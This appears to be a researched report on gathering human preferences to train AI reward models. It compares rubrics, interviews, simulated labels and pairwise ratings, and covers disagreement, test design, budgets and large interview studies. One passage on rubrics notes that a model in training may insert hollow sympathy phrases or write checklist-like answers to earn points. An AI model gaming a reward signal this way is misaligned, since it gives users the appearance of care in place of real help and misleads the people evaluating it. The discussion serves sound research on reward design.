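| Acknowledges the disappointment before giving advice | +8 |
| Asks when the next exam is | +4 |
| Gives a revision plan straight away | −5 |
| Implies that the user didn't work hard enough | −9 |

The best possible score is 12. An answer that acknowledges the disappointment and asks about the date gets 12/12, or 1. One that acknowledges the disappointment and then gives a plan gets (8 − 5)/12, or 0.25. The user hasn't mentioned a date, so the exception for close deadlines appears only as a question about it. These criteria apply only to this prompt, and the developer would need new ones for the driving test.

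To test the scores, Hitzig and colleagues asked 982 people to rank new answers to 140 of the prompts. People preferred the answer with the higher score in a little over 60% of individual comparisons, against 50% for guessing. The scores predicted the group's average ranking better, matching its order for about 75% of pairs. Large score gaps predicted people's choices much more reliably than small ones. The short version did about as well as the full one, so a few popular criteria provided most of the useful information on these answers.

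Once a criterion is clear, a language model can usually apply it. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a model using rubrics written for individual users favoured the same answer as human raters in 97.5% of 2,830 pairs. The pairs were easy, though, with average human ratings of 0.97 for the better answers and 0.12 for the worse ones. The raters used the same rubrics as the model, so the result doesn't show that the rubrics captured what the users wanted.

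Writing clear criteria is harder. For *Omni-Reward* (2025), a small group of PhD students wrote criteria for comparing AI outputs, and the researchers discarded 23% of the samples because the criteria were too vague or too specific. An interviewer can ask what a vague phrase like "really soon" means before it goes into a rubric. Developers can also learn rubrics from comments people make while they work. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) did this with experts' notes on essays, research proposals and medical chats. On average, its rubrics helped predict the experts' comments better than the other methods it tested.

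A rubric can still miss what the participant meant. For example, putting "I'm sorry to hear that" before a six-week timetable technically acknowledges the disappointment, and a model in training may learn to write such phrases because they earn points. Hitzig and colleagues warn that training on their scores could encourage long, checklist-like answers. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, reduce this risk by combining the rubric score with a score for the whole answer. If the two count equally, an answer that meets every criterion but scores only 0.4 as a whole receives a reward of 0.7. They trained four language models this way, adding automatic checks for requirements such as length limits, and the models' average scores on five benchmarks rose by 4.7 to 8.7 points. But GPT-5 wrote the rubrics without any human ratings, so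 the experiment doesn't show whether criteria from people would work better.

OpenAI has reported using the CoVal rubrics only to compare existing models, not to train one. In a later OpenAI paper, *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for traits such as honesty and openness to correction. The model did better than a comparable one on 44 of 53 benchmarks, including many unrelated to the training data. The researchers chose the traits themselves, and they list how to get society's input on them as an open question.

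Collective Constitutional AI, an older project, is the clearest precedent for training on the public's principles. Anthropic had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on statements about how an AI model should behave, then trained a model on the resulting principles. According to a summary by Human-AI Coevolution, the model showed less bias on nine social dimensions and did equally well on other tasks. The participants were not interviewed, however, and Klingefjord and colleagues criticise some of the resulting statements, such as "The AI should always do the right thing", as too vague to guide a model.

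### Letting a model answer for the participant

In the remaining approach, a language model reads the interview transcript, imitates the participant, and picks the better answer in thousands of pairs. These simulated labels then train an ordinary reward model with the Bradley–Terry formula. *P-GenRM* (2026) includes a prompt that could produce such labels. The prompt contains a user's description of themselves, answers they have preferred in the past, and two new answers. The language model returns a short rationale and a "1" or "2" for the better new answer.

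Simulated labels suit large-scale training because the imitation happens only once, when the labels are generated, and the reward model trained on them can be small and fast. A verbal reward model has to process the transcript for every answer it scores, which Blair and colleagues expect to take too much compute for large training runs.

However, the reward model is not trained on the reasons. Given the invented transcript, the imitator would choose the comforting reply over the timetable, perhaps noting that a plan could sound like blame. If the developer keeps only the choice, the reward model may again learn that short or gentle answers are better. It will learn how the deadline affects the choice only if some of the pairs mention one. The developer can have the imitator judge the same two answers with the exam a week, a month and six months away, which would be tedious for a person.

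A thousand labels from one interview also contain no more information about the participant than the interview did. Occasional errors by the imitator, like randomly flipped labels, shrink the score gaps but usually leave the preferred answer ahead. A consistent misunderstanding does more harm. If the imitator fails to apply the exception for close deadlines, it will choose comfort in the cases where the participant would want a plan, and more labels will only reinforce the reward model's error.

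The reward model can add errors of its own. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) found a correlation of only about 0.3 between human ratings of personalised answers and the scores of small reward models trained to predict them. Language models such as GPT-5.4 did no better as judges. Trained human raters agreed only moderately with one another, which limits how closely any single score can match their ratings. Before generating labels in bulk, a developer should have participants rate a small random sample of the same pairs. Those real choices can be used to check the imitator and test the reward model.

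### When participants disagree

Suppose a second participant says, "Give them the plan. When I failed, everyone felt sorry for me and nobody helped." Both participants understood the question. A developer training one AI model for both has to decide how to handle their disagreement, and the kind of training signal determines whether and how that disagreement shows up.

Each participant has their own verbal reward model, so the disagreement stays visible until the developer combines the scores. Suppose the first participant's model gives the timetable 0.1 and the comforting reply 0.8, while the second's gives them 0.9 and 0.2. A reply that offers brief comfort and a short plan gets 0.45 from both. The timetable and the comforting reply each have a higher average, 0.5, but the mixed reply gives the least satisfied participant a higher score than either. Blair and colleagues leave the choice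 of a rule for combining scores to future work and point to social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a group decision.

Their two studies also suggest that training a separate model for each person is more worthwhile when people's values differ widely. In the apple game, participants had such different ideas of respect that only one pair relied on the same features. A network trained on everyone's labels did no better than chance, even though it had 21 times as much data as each individual network. In the driving dilemmas, most people wanted to save lives and respect traffic rules, and the shared network did almost as well as the individual ones.

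Klingefjord and colleagues argue that most conflicts between values are only apparent. They think a slogan may hide a value that the other side can accept, or two values may belong in different contexts. Participants may also agree that a third value balances the two, such as asking the user whether they want to talk or start planning. Conflicts remained about 4% of the time, and the researchers left these out. They also ignored the one small cycle in the graph. This approach could produce answers that both participants like. But an arrow requires only a majority, so a developer can't tell a 55% vote from a 95% one from the arrows alone, and the losing side has no influence on which value comes first.

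Averaging the ratings in a rubric can hide disagreement. If four people rate "gives a revision plan straight away" at −6, −4, +7 and +7, the average is +1. A criterion that all four rate at +1, such as "uses short paragraphs", gets the same weight, even though nobody cares much about it. Hitzig and colleagues published the individual ratings, so developers can look for such splits or compute separate scores for different groups. Their short version removes conflicting criteria and, as they note, often reflects the dominant views among participants. Clear criteria don't settle every disagreement. *Omni-Reward* dropped another 15% of its samples because annotators couldn't agree on which output was better, even when given the criteria.

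Pooling simulated labels causes the same problem as pooling ordinary pairwise ratings, because the two imitated participants' opposite choices cancel out. The developer also decides how many labels each imitated participant contributes, and therefore how much each person's views count. One remedy is to give the reward model a short profile of the participant with each pair, so that it can learn different scores for different people. Another is to have every imitated participant judge every pair, which would be far too expensive with real annotators, and set aside the pairs they disagree on. The developer can then ask the real participants about those pairs, in case the imitator has exaggerated their differences or missed an answer that both would accept.

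## Testing interviews against simpler methods

Every method of scoring a transcript depends on the transcript showing what the participant would choose. Researchers can test this by checking whether a model predicts a participant's held-out choices better from the interview than from simpler data. So far, interviews have considerably improved predictions of people's attitudes but have hardly improved predictions of their decisions.

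### What a fair test needs

The held-out choices must be new to the model. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) predicts how 1,309 people ranked AI responses. It holds out whole conversations so that a model can't work out someone's view of one response from their rating of another in the same conversation. The researchers also ran a version that used only each person's earlier conversations, which is all a developer would have in practice.

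A comparison of interviews and pairwise ratings should give both methods the same amount of participants' time and the same learner. An hour-long interview may well beat ten pairwise ratings, but at a minute each, a participant could make 60 in that hour. If the learners differ, that difference may explain the result, as in the driving study by Blair and colleagues.

The test also needs two baselines. The first predicts the majority's choice for everyone. If 70% of people prefer the comforting reply for the user who failed the nursing exam, this baseline is right 70% of the time, so an interview-based model that is right 72% of the time has learned little about individuals. The second baseline, which Li and colleagues used for GATE, is the same language model with no information about the person. It can often predict what most people would say. It is the more realistic comparison for AI training,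 because the majority baseline requires other people's answers to the same question, and a reward model has to score answers that nobody has rated.

Participants should answer the held-out questions again a few weeks later, because a model can hardly predict answers that people themselves don't repeat. If they repeat 80% of their answers, the interview-based model has covered 2 of the 10 points between the majority baseline and the retest:

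share of the gap closed = (accuracy − majority baseline) / (retest consistency − majority baseline) = (72 − 70) / (80 − 70) = 20%.

Retest consistency isn't a strict ceiling on a model's accuracy, though, because a model can exceed it without any special insight into people. For example, someone who picks A 75% of the time repeats only 62.5% of their choices, but a model that always predicts A will be right 75% of the time.

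### Predicting attitudes

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest test, and its November 2026 version repeats the analysis with a newer language model. An AI interviewer talked with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. It followed a script from sociology about people's life stories and their views on social issues, and adapted its follow-up questions to their answers. Participants then filled in the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey of attitudes and living conditions, and played five economic games for real money. Two weeks later, they repeated everything except the interview.

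The researchers had Claude Opus 5.5 answer as each participant, giving it different information about that person each time. They removed 27 survey items that overlapped with other questions in the interview, and never showed the model a participant's answer to the item it was predicting.

| Information used | Survey items predicted correctly | Average error in the games (0–1 scale) |
|---|---|---|
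| Most common answer or average choice | 59.3% | 0.28 |
| Demographic details | 60.4% | 0.27 |
| A short self-description | 59.7% | 0.27 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.28 |
| Answers to other survey items | 69.3% | 0.29 |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.29 |
| The participant's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.21 |

On the survey items, interviews closed half of the accuracy gap between the majority baseline and the retest, and interviews combined with survey answers closed two thirds. Dividing accuracy by retest consistency would give interviews a score of 87%, but it would also give the majority baseline 75%.

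The model's answers also reflected information about individuals. With only demographic details, its answers matched the person's own 61% of the time and matched those of a model given no information about the person 75% of the time. With the interview and survey answers, its match with the person rose to 73%, and its match with the other model fell to 64%.

Survey answers alone did as well as the interview and took less time to collect, typically 55 minutes compared with two hours. They had an advantage because they resembled the items the model had to predict. The two sources were partly complementary: interviews did better on work, background and religion, while survey answers did better on attitudes to public issues.

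Much of the interview also added little accuracy. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of each transcript, leaving about 24 minutes' worth, accuracy fell from 69.4% to 67.1%. The remaining fifth still provided more than three quarters of the gain over the majority baseline. Several of the researchers now have stakes in companies that simulate human behaviour, but they designed the study and collected the data before founding them.

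The results also imply that a developer who has a model imitate participants and rate responses for them would underestimate how much people disagree, even if the imitations were fairly accurate for each person. Imitated answers varied only 70% as much as the real ones when the model had demographic details alone, and 87% as much when it had the interview and survey answers. Answers to different questions were also too strongly correlated. The average strength of the correlation between two items was 0.12 among the participants, 0.21 among the best-informed imitations and 0.36 among those based on demographics.

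### Predicting decisions

In one of the economic games, a player decides how much of a sum of money to share with someone else. The model did not predict such choices appreciably better than guessing the average, however much information it had about the participants. Participants' inconsistency can't fully explain this, because they matched their own earlier choices more closely than any version of the model did. When imitating participants, the model leaned towards the choices that earn the most money, and giving it more information about a person did not correct this. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express without showing how they act on them when money or reputation is at stake.

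*What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (Su, Liu and Hu, 2026) tested predictions of how people answer moral and everyday dilemmas, which are closer to the judgments that developers hope to get from interviews. In a typed interview of about an hour, an AI interviewer asked 46 adults ten open questions on subjects such as their fears, relationships and compromises, then three to five adaptive follow-ups. The participants then answered 25 questions that had no correct answer, such as how they would respond to a friend who keeps cancelling plans. GPT-5 predicted these answers from different parts of the transcript.

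| Information used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 39.2% |
| Answers to the ten main questions | 39.5% |
| Full transcript, including adaptive follow-ups | 40.0% |
| The interviewer's summary | 38.8% |
| Most common answer among the other participants | 40.7% |

The full transcript was 0.8 points better than no information, but the data are compatible with anything from a 2.4-point loss to a 4.1-point gain. The study could easily have missed a small benefit, but it would probably have detected one as large as the nine points that interviews added to demographics in Park and colleagues' survey.

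Su and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 examine GPT-5's 453 wrong predictions on the multiple-choice questions. For 85% of them, Claude found nothing in the transcript that separated the participant's choice from the other options. In the rest, GPT-5 had overlooked a useful passage, failed to combine several passages, or drawn the wrong conclusion.

Knowing the outcome may affect how an auditor judges the evidence, so the researchers ran a second audit in which Claude saw neither the answers nor the predictions. Claude found relevant evidence for 52% of the 782 combinations of participant and question, but the participant had said something explicit about that kind of situation in only nine of them. Where there was evidence, the option that evidence favoured matched the participant's real choice 35% of the time, while the most common answer matched it 48% of the time.

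For example, someone's description of themselves as loyal and forgiving is relevant to how they would treat a friend who keeps cancelling, but it doesn't settle whether they would talk it over or stop making plans. The interviews did contain information about personality. With the adaptive follow-ups, GPT-5's two guesses included the participant's self-reported Myers–Briggs personality type 54.3% of the time, up from 32.6% without the follow-ups. Su and colleagues conclude that such interviews "elicit traits, not decision policies". Interviews also improved predictions of personality in Park and colleagues' study.

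That conclusion may be too strong, because the participants never answered the dilemmas a second time. Each of five pairs of questions posed one trade-off in two ways, and participants took the same position on both versions in only 32.6% of cases. They may have seen real differences between the versions. But if many of their answers would have changed by the next day, nobody could have predicted them from a transcript, and the audit's result would reflect a problem with the questions rather than the interview.

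The instructions to GPT-5 may also have made its predictions from the interviews less accurate. When it had a transcript, the researchers told it to use only that and no outside common sense. When it had none, they asked how an ordinary person would answer. A sensible predictor would start from the ordinary answer and depart from it only if the transcript gave a strong reason to. The researchers did not test whether a model that used both the transcript and common sense would beat the majority baseline.

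No one checked the audits by hand, although a second AI model agreed with 91% of the labels on the incorrect predictions. Most participants were in their twenties.

### Adaptive and fixed questions compared

Park and colleagues had no group that answered only fixed questions, so their study can't show whether the adaptive follow-ups helped. Su and colleagues tested this with 26 of their participants, who also answered four fixed follow-ups, including one about a time they had broken a rule they usually follow. Accuracy was 40.2% with the adaptive follow-ups and 39.4% with the fixed ones. Adaptive questions gave the better predictions for 12 people and fixed questions for 14. The comparison wasn't entirely even, since the fixed questions and answers were about a quarter shorter, and participants answered the fixed questions after the dilemmas, which could have influenced what they said.

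*AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger, preregistered comparison. The researchers randomly assigned homeowners to an AI interview about replacing windows and doors (139 people) or to fixed open questions on the same topics (154 people). Both groups answered aloud. Afterwards, everyone rated two mailers and two commercials from a real company and ranked two sets of three marketing claims. A language model then predicted each person's ratings and rankings from their spoken answers.

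The AI interviewer got people to cover more themes and talk for longer, an average of 8.1 minutes compared with 4.3 for the fixed questions, but the predictions were no better. In both groups, the model's average error was 1.03 points on a five-point scale, and it put about 67% of the pairs of claims in the right order. When the model had only demographic details, its average error was 1.08 points for the AI interview group and 1.10 for the fixed-question group. The interviews don't account for all of the small improvement over demographic details alone, because the researchers had also given the model questionnaire answers about traits such as price consciousness.

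Adaptive questions were better for discovering what people cared about. Deng and colleagues used a language model to extract 252 customer needs from the transcripts. The AI interviews brought up 238 of them and the fixed questions 188, at the same cost per interview. The AI interviewer found about 112 needs in 24 interviews, compared with 109 for professional human interviewers. The total of 252 overstates the number of distinct needs, since the ten most common include four ways of saying that people want a good price. Still, the result suggests adaptive interviews could help a developer find criteria for a rubric, even if they don't show how much weight a particular person would give each one.

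### Adding an interview to existing ratings

A developer who already has someone's ratings needs to know whether an interview would add anything. Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi (2026) tested this with photographs in *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment*. Thirty people in their twenties each rated 300 photos from 1 to 5, then answered 35 questions from an AI interviewer about the images and experiences they liked. The researchers fine-tuned a neural network on 255 of each person's ratings. A language model used the interview and the errors in earlier predictions to suggest further features, such as a picture's mood or story, and scored the photos on them. A final model combined these scores with the network's predictions for the 45 remaining photos.

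The combined system had an average error of 0.549 points, compared with 0.561 for the network alone, a statistically significant difference. It also matched people's original ratings more closely than their own repeat ratings of the same photos did more than two weeks later. Other participants were the least accurate, even though they had seen the 255 ratings and a summary of the interview. Their errors tended to lean towards their own taste.

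Abe and colleagues say that the interview played a crucial role, but it reduced the error by only 0.003 points on a five-point scale. Without the interview, the same system had an error of 0.552. They point out that the system was significantly better than the network only when it had the interview, but this doesn't show that the versions with and without the interview differ from each other. With another type of final model, the error was 0.553 either way.

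Random variation in people's ratings could help explain why the model predicted their first ratings better than their own second ratings did. If someone's ratings vary randomly around a stable taste, two of their ratings will typically differ from each other by about 1.4 times as much as each differs from that taste. A model that has learned the taste from 255 ratings can therefore predict the first rating better than the second rating does. With so many ratings, an interview may also have had little to add. It might add more for someone who had rated only ten photos.

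### How close the questions are to the choices

How much an interview helps seems to depend on whether people talk about the things the model later has to predict. Park and colleagues analyzed their transcripts and found that participants had stated the answer to about one survey item in ten and given a basis for inferring it for about four in ten. For example, someone who mentions studying full time probably doesn't have a supervisor at work. Su and colleagues' auditor found an explicit statement about the situation for only about 1% of the combinations of participant and question. The two analyses used different definitions, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but they are consistent with the difference in accuracy.

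People naturally mention their attitudes and circumstances when they describe their lives. But a decision depends on how a person weighs several considerations at once, which people seldom describe unless someone asks about a similar case. Park and colleagues provide the best evidence that this difference matters, because the same interviews and model helped with survey items but not with games. Comparisons between the studies are weaker evidence, since the studies also differ in participants, models and questions.

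Questionnaire data can also help when they closely resemble the answers being predicted. Garzón, Baron and colleagues (2026), in *From Demographics to Survey Anchors*, had a language model imitate participants in a European survey on ageing and predict their attitudes to retirement and money. When the model had about 175 of a person's survey answers, its predictions varied more realistically than when it had only demographics. It also made more of the mistakes that real people make on questions about financial knowledge.

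Deng and colleagues tested closeness more directly. They gave the model each participant's response to one commercial before it predicted their response to the other, and did the same for mailers and for sets of claims. The average rating error fell from 1.03 to 0.85 points, a much larger improvement than the whole interview had brought over demographic details. But the share of pairs ranked in the right order rose only from 67% to 69%, which could be chance.

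The researchers suggest that a single response shows how positively a person tends to rate things. If so, it would be less useful for predicting pairwise ratings, which general leniency hardly affects. The rankings are a better guide to RLHF, but they were still hard to predict. Even when the model was given the participant's own explanation of the ranking it had to predict, it ordered only about 81% of the pairs correctly.

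Even questions about concrete experiences can be too far removed from the choices being predicted. Su and colleagues used fixed follow-up questions about real compromises and broken rules, and GPT-5 often cited the answers, but its predictions did not improve. To predict choices between AI answers, an interviewer would probably have to discuss actual AI answers. In the nursing example, showing the participant the two replies and asking what would make them switch would be more useful than asking a general question about kindness. Such an interview would look much like a short series of pairwise ratings with follow-up questions.

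### The missing experiment

These studies all test how well a model predicts particular people. A developer also needs to know which data produce a better reward model, and no published study appears to have compared reward models trained on interviews with those trained on pairwise ratings collected at the same cost.

The closest precedent, *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), compares two ways of collecting ratings. Participants gave feedback for the same length of time through an ordinary pairwise screen and through an interactive one that let them compare groups of behaviours. They provided 86.7% more preferences on average with the interactive screen. When the researchers trained on the feedback, the interactive screen led to better behaviour in seven out of ten sessions. If the two screens were equally good, a result at least that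 strong would occur by chance 17% of the time, so the evidence is only suggestive. The design is still the right one, because it holds participants' time constant and judges each method by what the trained system does.

An experiment on interviews could begin by having all participants choose between two AI answers for each of 40 prompts. The researchers would collect these held-out choices first so that the interview can't influence them. They would then randomly assign participants to an hour of pairwise ratings, an hour-long AI interview about similar prompts, or half an hour of each. Another group could answer fixed written questions, to show whether adapting the questions makes a difference. If the AI interviews cost more per hour than the ratings, the researchers should spend the difference on extra ratings.

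Every group should again use the same learner. One language model could read each participant's ratings or transcript and predict their choices on thousands of new pairs, and the researchers could then train a reward model on those predictions. They should also give the language model the same information about how people usually choose in every group, to avoid the handicap that Su and colleagues' instructions may have created. For the ratings group, they should train a second reward model directly on the ratings, since developers normally use that method and interviews would have to outperform it.

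Researchers could compare each reward model's accuracy on the held-out choices with the majority baseline and with a model given no information about the participants. Accuracy doesn't reflect how far apart the models' scores are, so they should also measure the loss. They should also test the reward models on people who took no part in the training, to help a developer who wants one AI model for everybody.

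The experiment would have to be larger than most of those above. Suppose the reward models predict about 65% of choices correctly and each participant makes 40 choices. Accuracy might then have a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points between participants, partly through chance and partly because some people are easier to predict. A difference of 3 points between two groups would be 0.3 standard deviations, and detecting it would take about 180 people per group by the usual rule of thumb (16/0.3²).

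In the last stage, the researchers would train a copy of the same AI model with each reward model and have new participants compare the copies' answers without knowing which copy wrote them. This comparison matters because a reward model can predict existing choices well and still give high scores to bad answers that appear only during training.

The original participants should also repeat the 40 choices a few weeks after their session, to measure retest consistency and show whether the interview had changed anyone's mind. If interviewed participants change their choices more often than those who only rated answers, a reward model trained on their interviews might predict the later choices better than the earlier ones. The researchers should decide before collecting any data which set of choices they will use to score the models.

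## Choosing between ratings, interviews and a mixture

Until someone runs that experiment, developers must divide their budgets without knowing which data would produce the better reward model. They can still work out how many ratings they could buy for the price of an interview, spend a little on both, and use the early results to decide how to spend the rest.

### What an interview costs in ratings

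Blair and colleagues timed the same people on the dialogue and on labelling. In the apple game, the dialogue took an average of 15 minutes 57 seconds, and labelling 50 recordings took 13 minutes 37 seconds, or about 16 seconds each. One dialogue therefore took as long as about 59 labels. In the driving study, where the dialogues were longer and the labels quicker, one dialogue took as long as about 78 labels. The small networks compared with the dialogue learned from only 30 labels per person, so the dialogue's better result in the apple game doesn't show that it was the better use of participants' time.

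Comparing two AI answers takes longer than judging a short recording. If each comparison takes a minute, a participant could make only 16 in the time a 16-minute dialogue takes. But an interview about real AI answers would also take longer, because the participant has to read them.

Deng and colleagues put the cost of a half-hour AI interview at $33.33, made up of $10 for the participant, $3.33 for Prolific and $20 for the interview platform. A professional human interviewer charges about $150 for the same half hour, on top of the participant's pay. Participants in the kidney interviews in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* received at least $20 each, but this leaves out the cost of the researchers' time, since they did the interviewing themselves.

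Few prices for ratings are public, and Lambert gives only the cost of a whole contract. At the rate Deng and colleagues paid, including Prolific's fee, a minute of a participant's time costs $0.44, which is close to the $0.50 per rating in the example by Ghafouri and colleagues. At $0.44 per one-minute rating, an AI interview costs as much as 75 ratings but takes only 30 minutes of the participant's time. The interview platform's fee accounts for the difference, so a developer with its own AI interviewer might pay much less.

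Interviews are also cheaper relative to ratings when participants are paid more. If a doctor earns $200 an hour and the recruitment fee is again a third of the pay, the same interview costs about $153, as much as 35 one-minute ratings. The platform fee is still $20, now a small part of the total.

Ratings may also go out of date sooner than interviews. Lambert explains that preference data works best when the answers come from the model in training or a closely related one, so developers need new ratings as their models change. A view that a participant gives in an interview, such as that comfort should come before a plan, doesn't depend on which model wrote the answers. A developer could use one transcript to judge the answers of several models in turn, after checking that it still predicts the participant's choices between new answers.

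### When each is the better buy

Ratings work better than interviews when people share a standard and the differences in quality are clear. If one translation of a recipe leaves out an ingredient, nearly everyone will choose the other, and an interviewer would learn little by asking why. Blair and colleagues also conclude that their dialogues matter less when people's preferences are similar and data are plentiful. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 if people agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. Kappa was 0.34 in the apple game, where personal models did better than a shared one, and 0.46 in the driving study, where a shared model did about as well. Two studies are too few to set a cut-off, and low agreement may come from an unclear question rather than different values.

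Ratings also suit judgments that people struggle to put into words. One participant in the driving study decided several cases on "first instinct" or "vibes". If an interviewer had pressed this person for reasons, they might have invented some.

Interviews are more promising than ratings when people's values differ, examples are few or nobody is sure what a good answer looks like. Suppose a developer has only 30 prompts from people caring for a parent with dementia, and raters compare two answers to each. More ratings would show more precisely how opinion divides, but not what both answers are missing. In an interview, a carer might say that neither answer acknowledges how exhausted they are.

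Before paying for interviews, the developer can ask some annotators to explain their choices in writing. A comment that takes two minutes to write costs about $0.90 at the same rate, so one AI interview costs as much as 37 comments. Trying comments first is sensible because answers to adaptive questions haven't clearly predicted choices better than answers to fixed ones.

### A mixed design for $50,000

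Suppose a developer has $50,000 for data on how an AI model should answer people in distress. Suppose also that a rating costs $0.50, an AI interview costs $33.33, and an hour with a professional interviewer costs about $325, including the participant's pay. These figures leave out staff time and computing. The developer could spend the money as follows.

| Purchase | Number | Cost |
|---|---|---|
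| Cognitive interviews to repair the question, one hour each | 20 | $6,500 |
| Pairwise ratings | 54,000 | $27,000 |
| Repeated items, 20 for each of 150 annotators | 3,000 | $1,500 |
| Ten extra ratings for each of 400 pairs with split votes | 4,000 | $2,000 |
| AI interviews about contested or unstable pairs | 300 | $10,000 |
| Choices a few weeks after the interview, 20 per participant | 6,000 | $3,000 |

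The cognitive interviews come first, in two rounds of ten. They cost as much as 13,000 ratings, which is a lot for this budget but only 1.3% of the $500,000 contract Lambert describes. Developers often discard early batches, and if a clearer question saves one of them, the interviews may save as much money as they cost.

The 150 annotators then make 360 ratings each, which covers 18,000 pairs with three annotators per pair. Three votes are too few to identify contested pairs reliably, though. Even if 90% of people prefer answer A, three annotators will disagree 27% of the time. Ten more ratings cost $5 and can show whether opinion is divided, so the developer should buy those before paying $33.33 for an interview.

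If each AI interview covers three pairs and six people discuss each pair, 300 interviews cover 150 pairs. Where annotators disagree, three of the six people should come from each side. About 15 of the pairs should be ordinary ones chosen at random, to show what interviews reveal about pairs with no apparent problem. A few weeks later, participants choose again between the answers they discussed and also judge 17 new pairs. The repeated choices show whether any changes of mind lasted, and the new judgments test whether the transcripts predict new choices.

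### When to move the money

The developer shouldn't commit the whole budget at the start. After the first few thousand ratings, the repeated items may show that annotators often contradict themselves, even on pairs where most people agree. If so, the developer should pause the ratings and spend the money on fixing the question or screening the annotators.

If the answers are steady, the developer can train one reward model on half of the ratings and another on all of them, then compare their losses on held-out choices. A large improvement from the second half is a reason to buy more ratings. If the loss barely improves, more similar ratings probably won't help much, and it makes more sense to try new prompts or interviews.

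Interviews also have diminishing returns. In the study by Deng and colleagues, 24 AI interviews uncovered about 4.7 customer needs each, while the other 115 added 1.1 each. A developer interviewing people to find rubric criteria can stop when new transcripts yield none that would change how answers are scored.

What participants say in interviews should also affect the budget. If they disagree over a pair because they understood the question differently, the developer should spend money next on fixing the question. If they understood it the same way but hold different values, the developer still needs ratings from a representative sample to learn how common each view is, because a few interviews can't show this.

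The developer can also run a small version of the missing experiment by randomly assigning one group of annotators to an AI interview and another to 75 extra ratings, which cost about as much as the interview. If the extra ratings predict held-out choices at least as well as the AI interviews do, the developer should drop the AI interviews and keep the cognitive interviews.

### Interviews with 80,000 people

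AI interviewers have made very large studies possible. Anthropic (2025) introduced Anthropic Interviewer, a version of Claude that drafts questions for researchers to edit, conducts the interviews and helps analyse them. In its first test, it interviewed 1,250 professionals from crowdwork platforms for 10 to 15 minutes each about how they used AI at work. Afterwards, 97.6% rated their satisfaction at 5 or more out of 7.

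Later that month, the company invited Claude users to talk about their hopes and fears for AI. In one week, 80,508 people in 159 countries took part, in 70 languages, according to Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*. At 10 to 15 minutes each, the interviews total 13,000 to 20,000 hours. Professional interviewers charging $300 an hour would have cost $4 million to $6 million.

The follow-up questions sometimes changed what people said they wanted. Many began by talking about productivity, but when the interviewer asked what being more productive would make possible, some said they wanted more time with their families. An AI model trained only on their first answers might learn to help people fit more work into the day.

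Open conversations also leave gaps in the data. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) used the same interviews to study work, but 42% of respondents gave no clear indication of how AI had affected their productivity, and the researchers could infer career stage for only about half. A developer who needs everyone's answer to a particular question is safer asking it in a fixed form.

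Anthropic describes the link to training only in general terms. In 2025 it said such conversations "can help" improve Claude's character and training, and it now says the findings "help shape how we build Claude". Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* adds that the team turns its research into changes to Claude's behaviour, new evaluations and product improvements. None of these publications describes training a reward model on the transcripts or measures how the interviews affected Claude.

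Anthropic is more specific about how it used a study of ordinary conversations rather than interviews. The study examined a random sample of one million conversations and found that about 6% involved people seeking personal guidance. Anthropic says this research shaped the training of Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview, including work on excessive praise. Developers should therefore also compare interviews with what they can learn from existing conversations.

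Researchers can't answer some questions with pairwise ratings. Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026), a study of about 2,000 Claude users, found that wellbeing tended to be more closely linked to how people approached AI than to how much they used Claude. A choice between two answers covers only a single exchange, so it can't reveal such a pattern.

### Who agrees to be interviewed

Even 80,508 interviews can give a skewed picture. The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want* points out that the participants were active Claude users, and that the interviewer was a product of the company running the study and asked about positive visions first. An Anthropic survey of nearly 52,000 Americans suggests how much the choice of participants can matter. Among people who used AI at work every day, 54% worried about job loss, compared with 70% of those who didn't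 use AI at all. Interviewing more Claude users would not correct for leaving out people who don't use AI.

Interview studies also lose participants. Particle.news' *Anthropic’s 81,000-User Survey Finds AI Users Chase Productivity* reports that Anthropic filtered 112,846 responses down to 80,508, removing 29%. Whether this affects the results depends on why those responses were removed. If many people gave up because the interview was long or personal, the remaining transcripts would overrepresent patient and talkative people.

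Interviews by appointment also lose participants. Deng and colleagues planned about 30 interviews with human interviewers but held only 24 because so many people failed to appear. They excluded only five people from the AI interviews for incomplete answers. Studies that ask people to return for more sessions can lose even more participants. In the two-week kidney studies by Boerstler and colleagues, only 63% of participants gave enough answers for the analysis.

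With a mixed design, the developer can detect some of this bias, because they already have ratings from the people who decline an interview. Suppose 100 annotators prefer the comforting reply for the user who failed the nursing exam and 100 prefer the revision plan. If 60 of the first group and 30 of the second accept an interview, twice as many transcripts will come from people who preferred the comforting reply. Counting each transcript from the second group twice restores the balance, but it can't recover reasons that only the people who declined would have given.

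Fair pay can widen the range of people who take part. The kidney researchers paid proportional bonuses for interviews longer than 45 minutes, so participants with more to say were paid for the extra time. They also told people about the medical subject in advance and asked those with personal experience of a transplant to consent again. Everyone could skip questions or stop at any time. These precautions may lose a few participants, but people who feel unable to leave an interview are unlikely to give careful answers.

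### Keeping transcripts private

A rating reveals little about the person who gave it, while an interview may cover their health, family or employer. Removing names doesn't always make a transcript anonymous. A colleague might recognise a participant from a story about a sister who failed her nursing exam twice, especially if the transcript also mentions their town.

Anthropic's studies show that one interview can have many uses. The company published the transcripts of the 1,250 professionals with their consent. For the larger study, staff checked the quotations they published for identifying details. Anthropic may store the December 2025 interviews for up to five years and use them to improve its models. For interviews since 23 March 2026, Anthropic says it may share responses with outside researchers or journalists, depending on participants' choices during the session. It may also combine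 the responses with aggregated summaries of how people use Claude.

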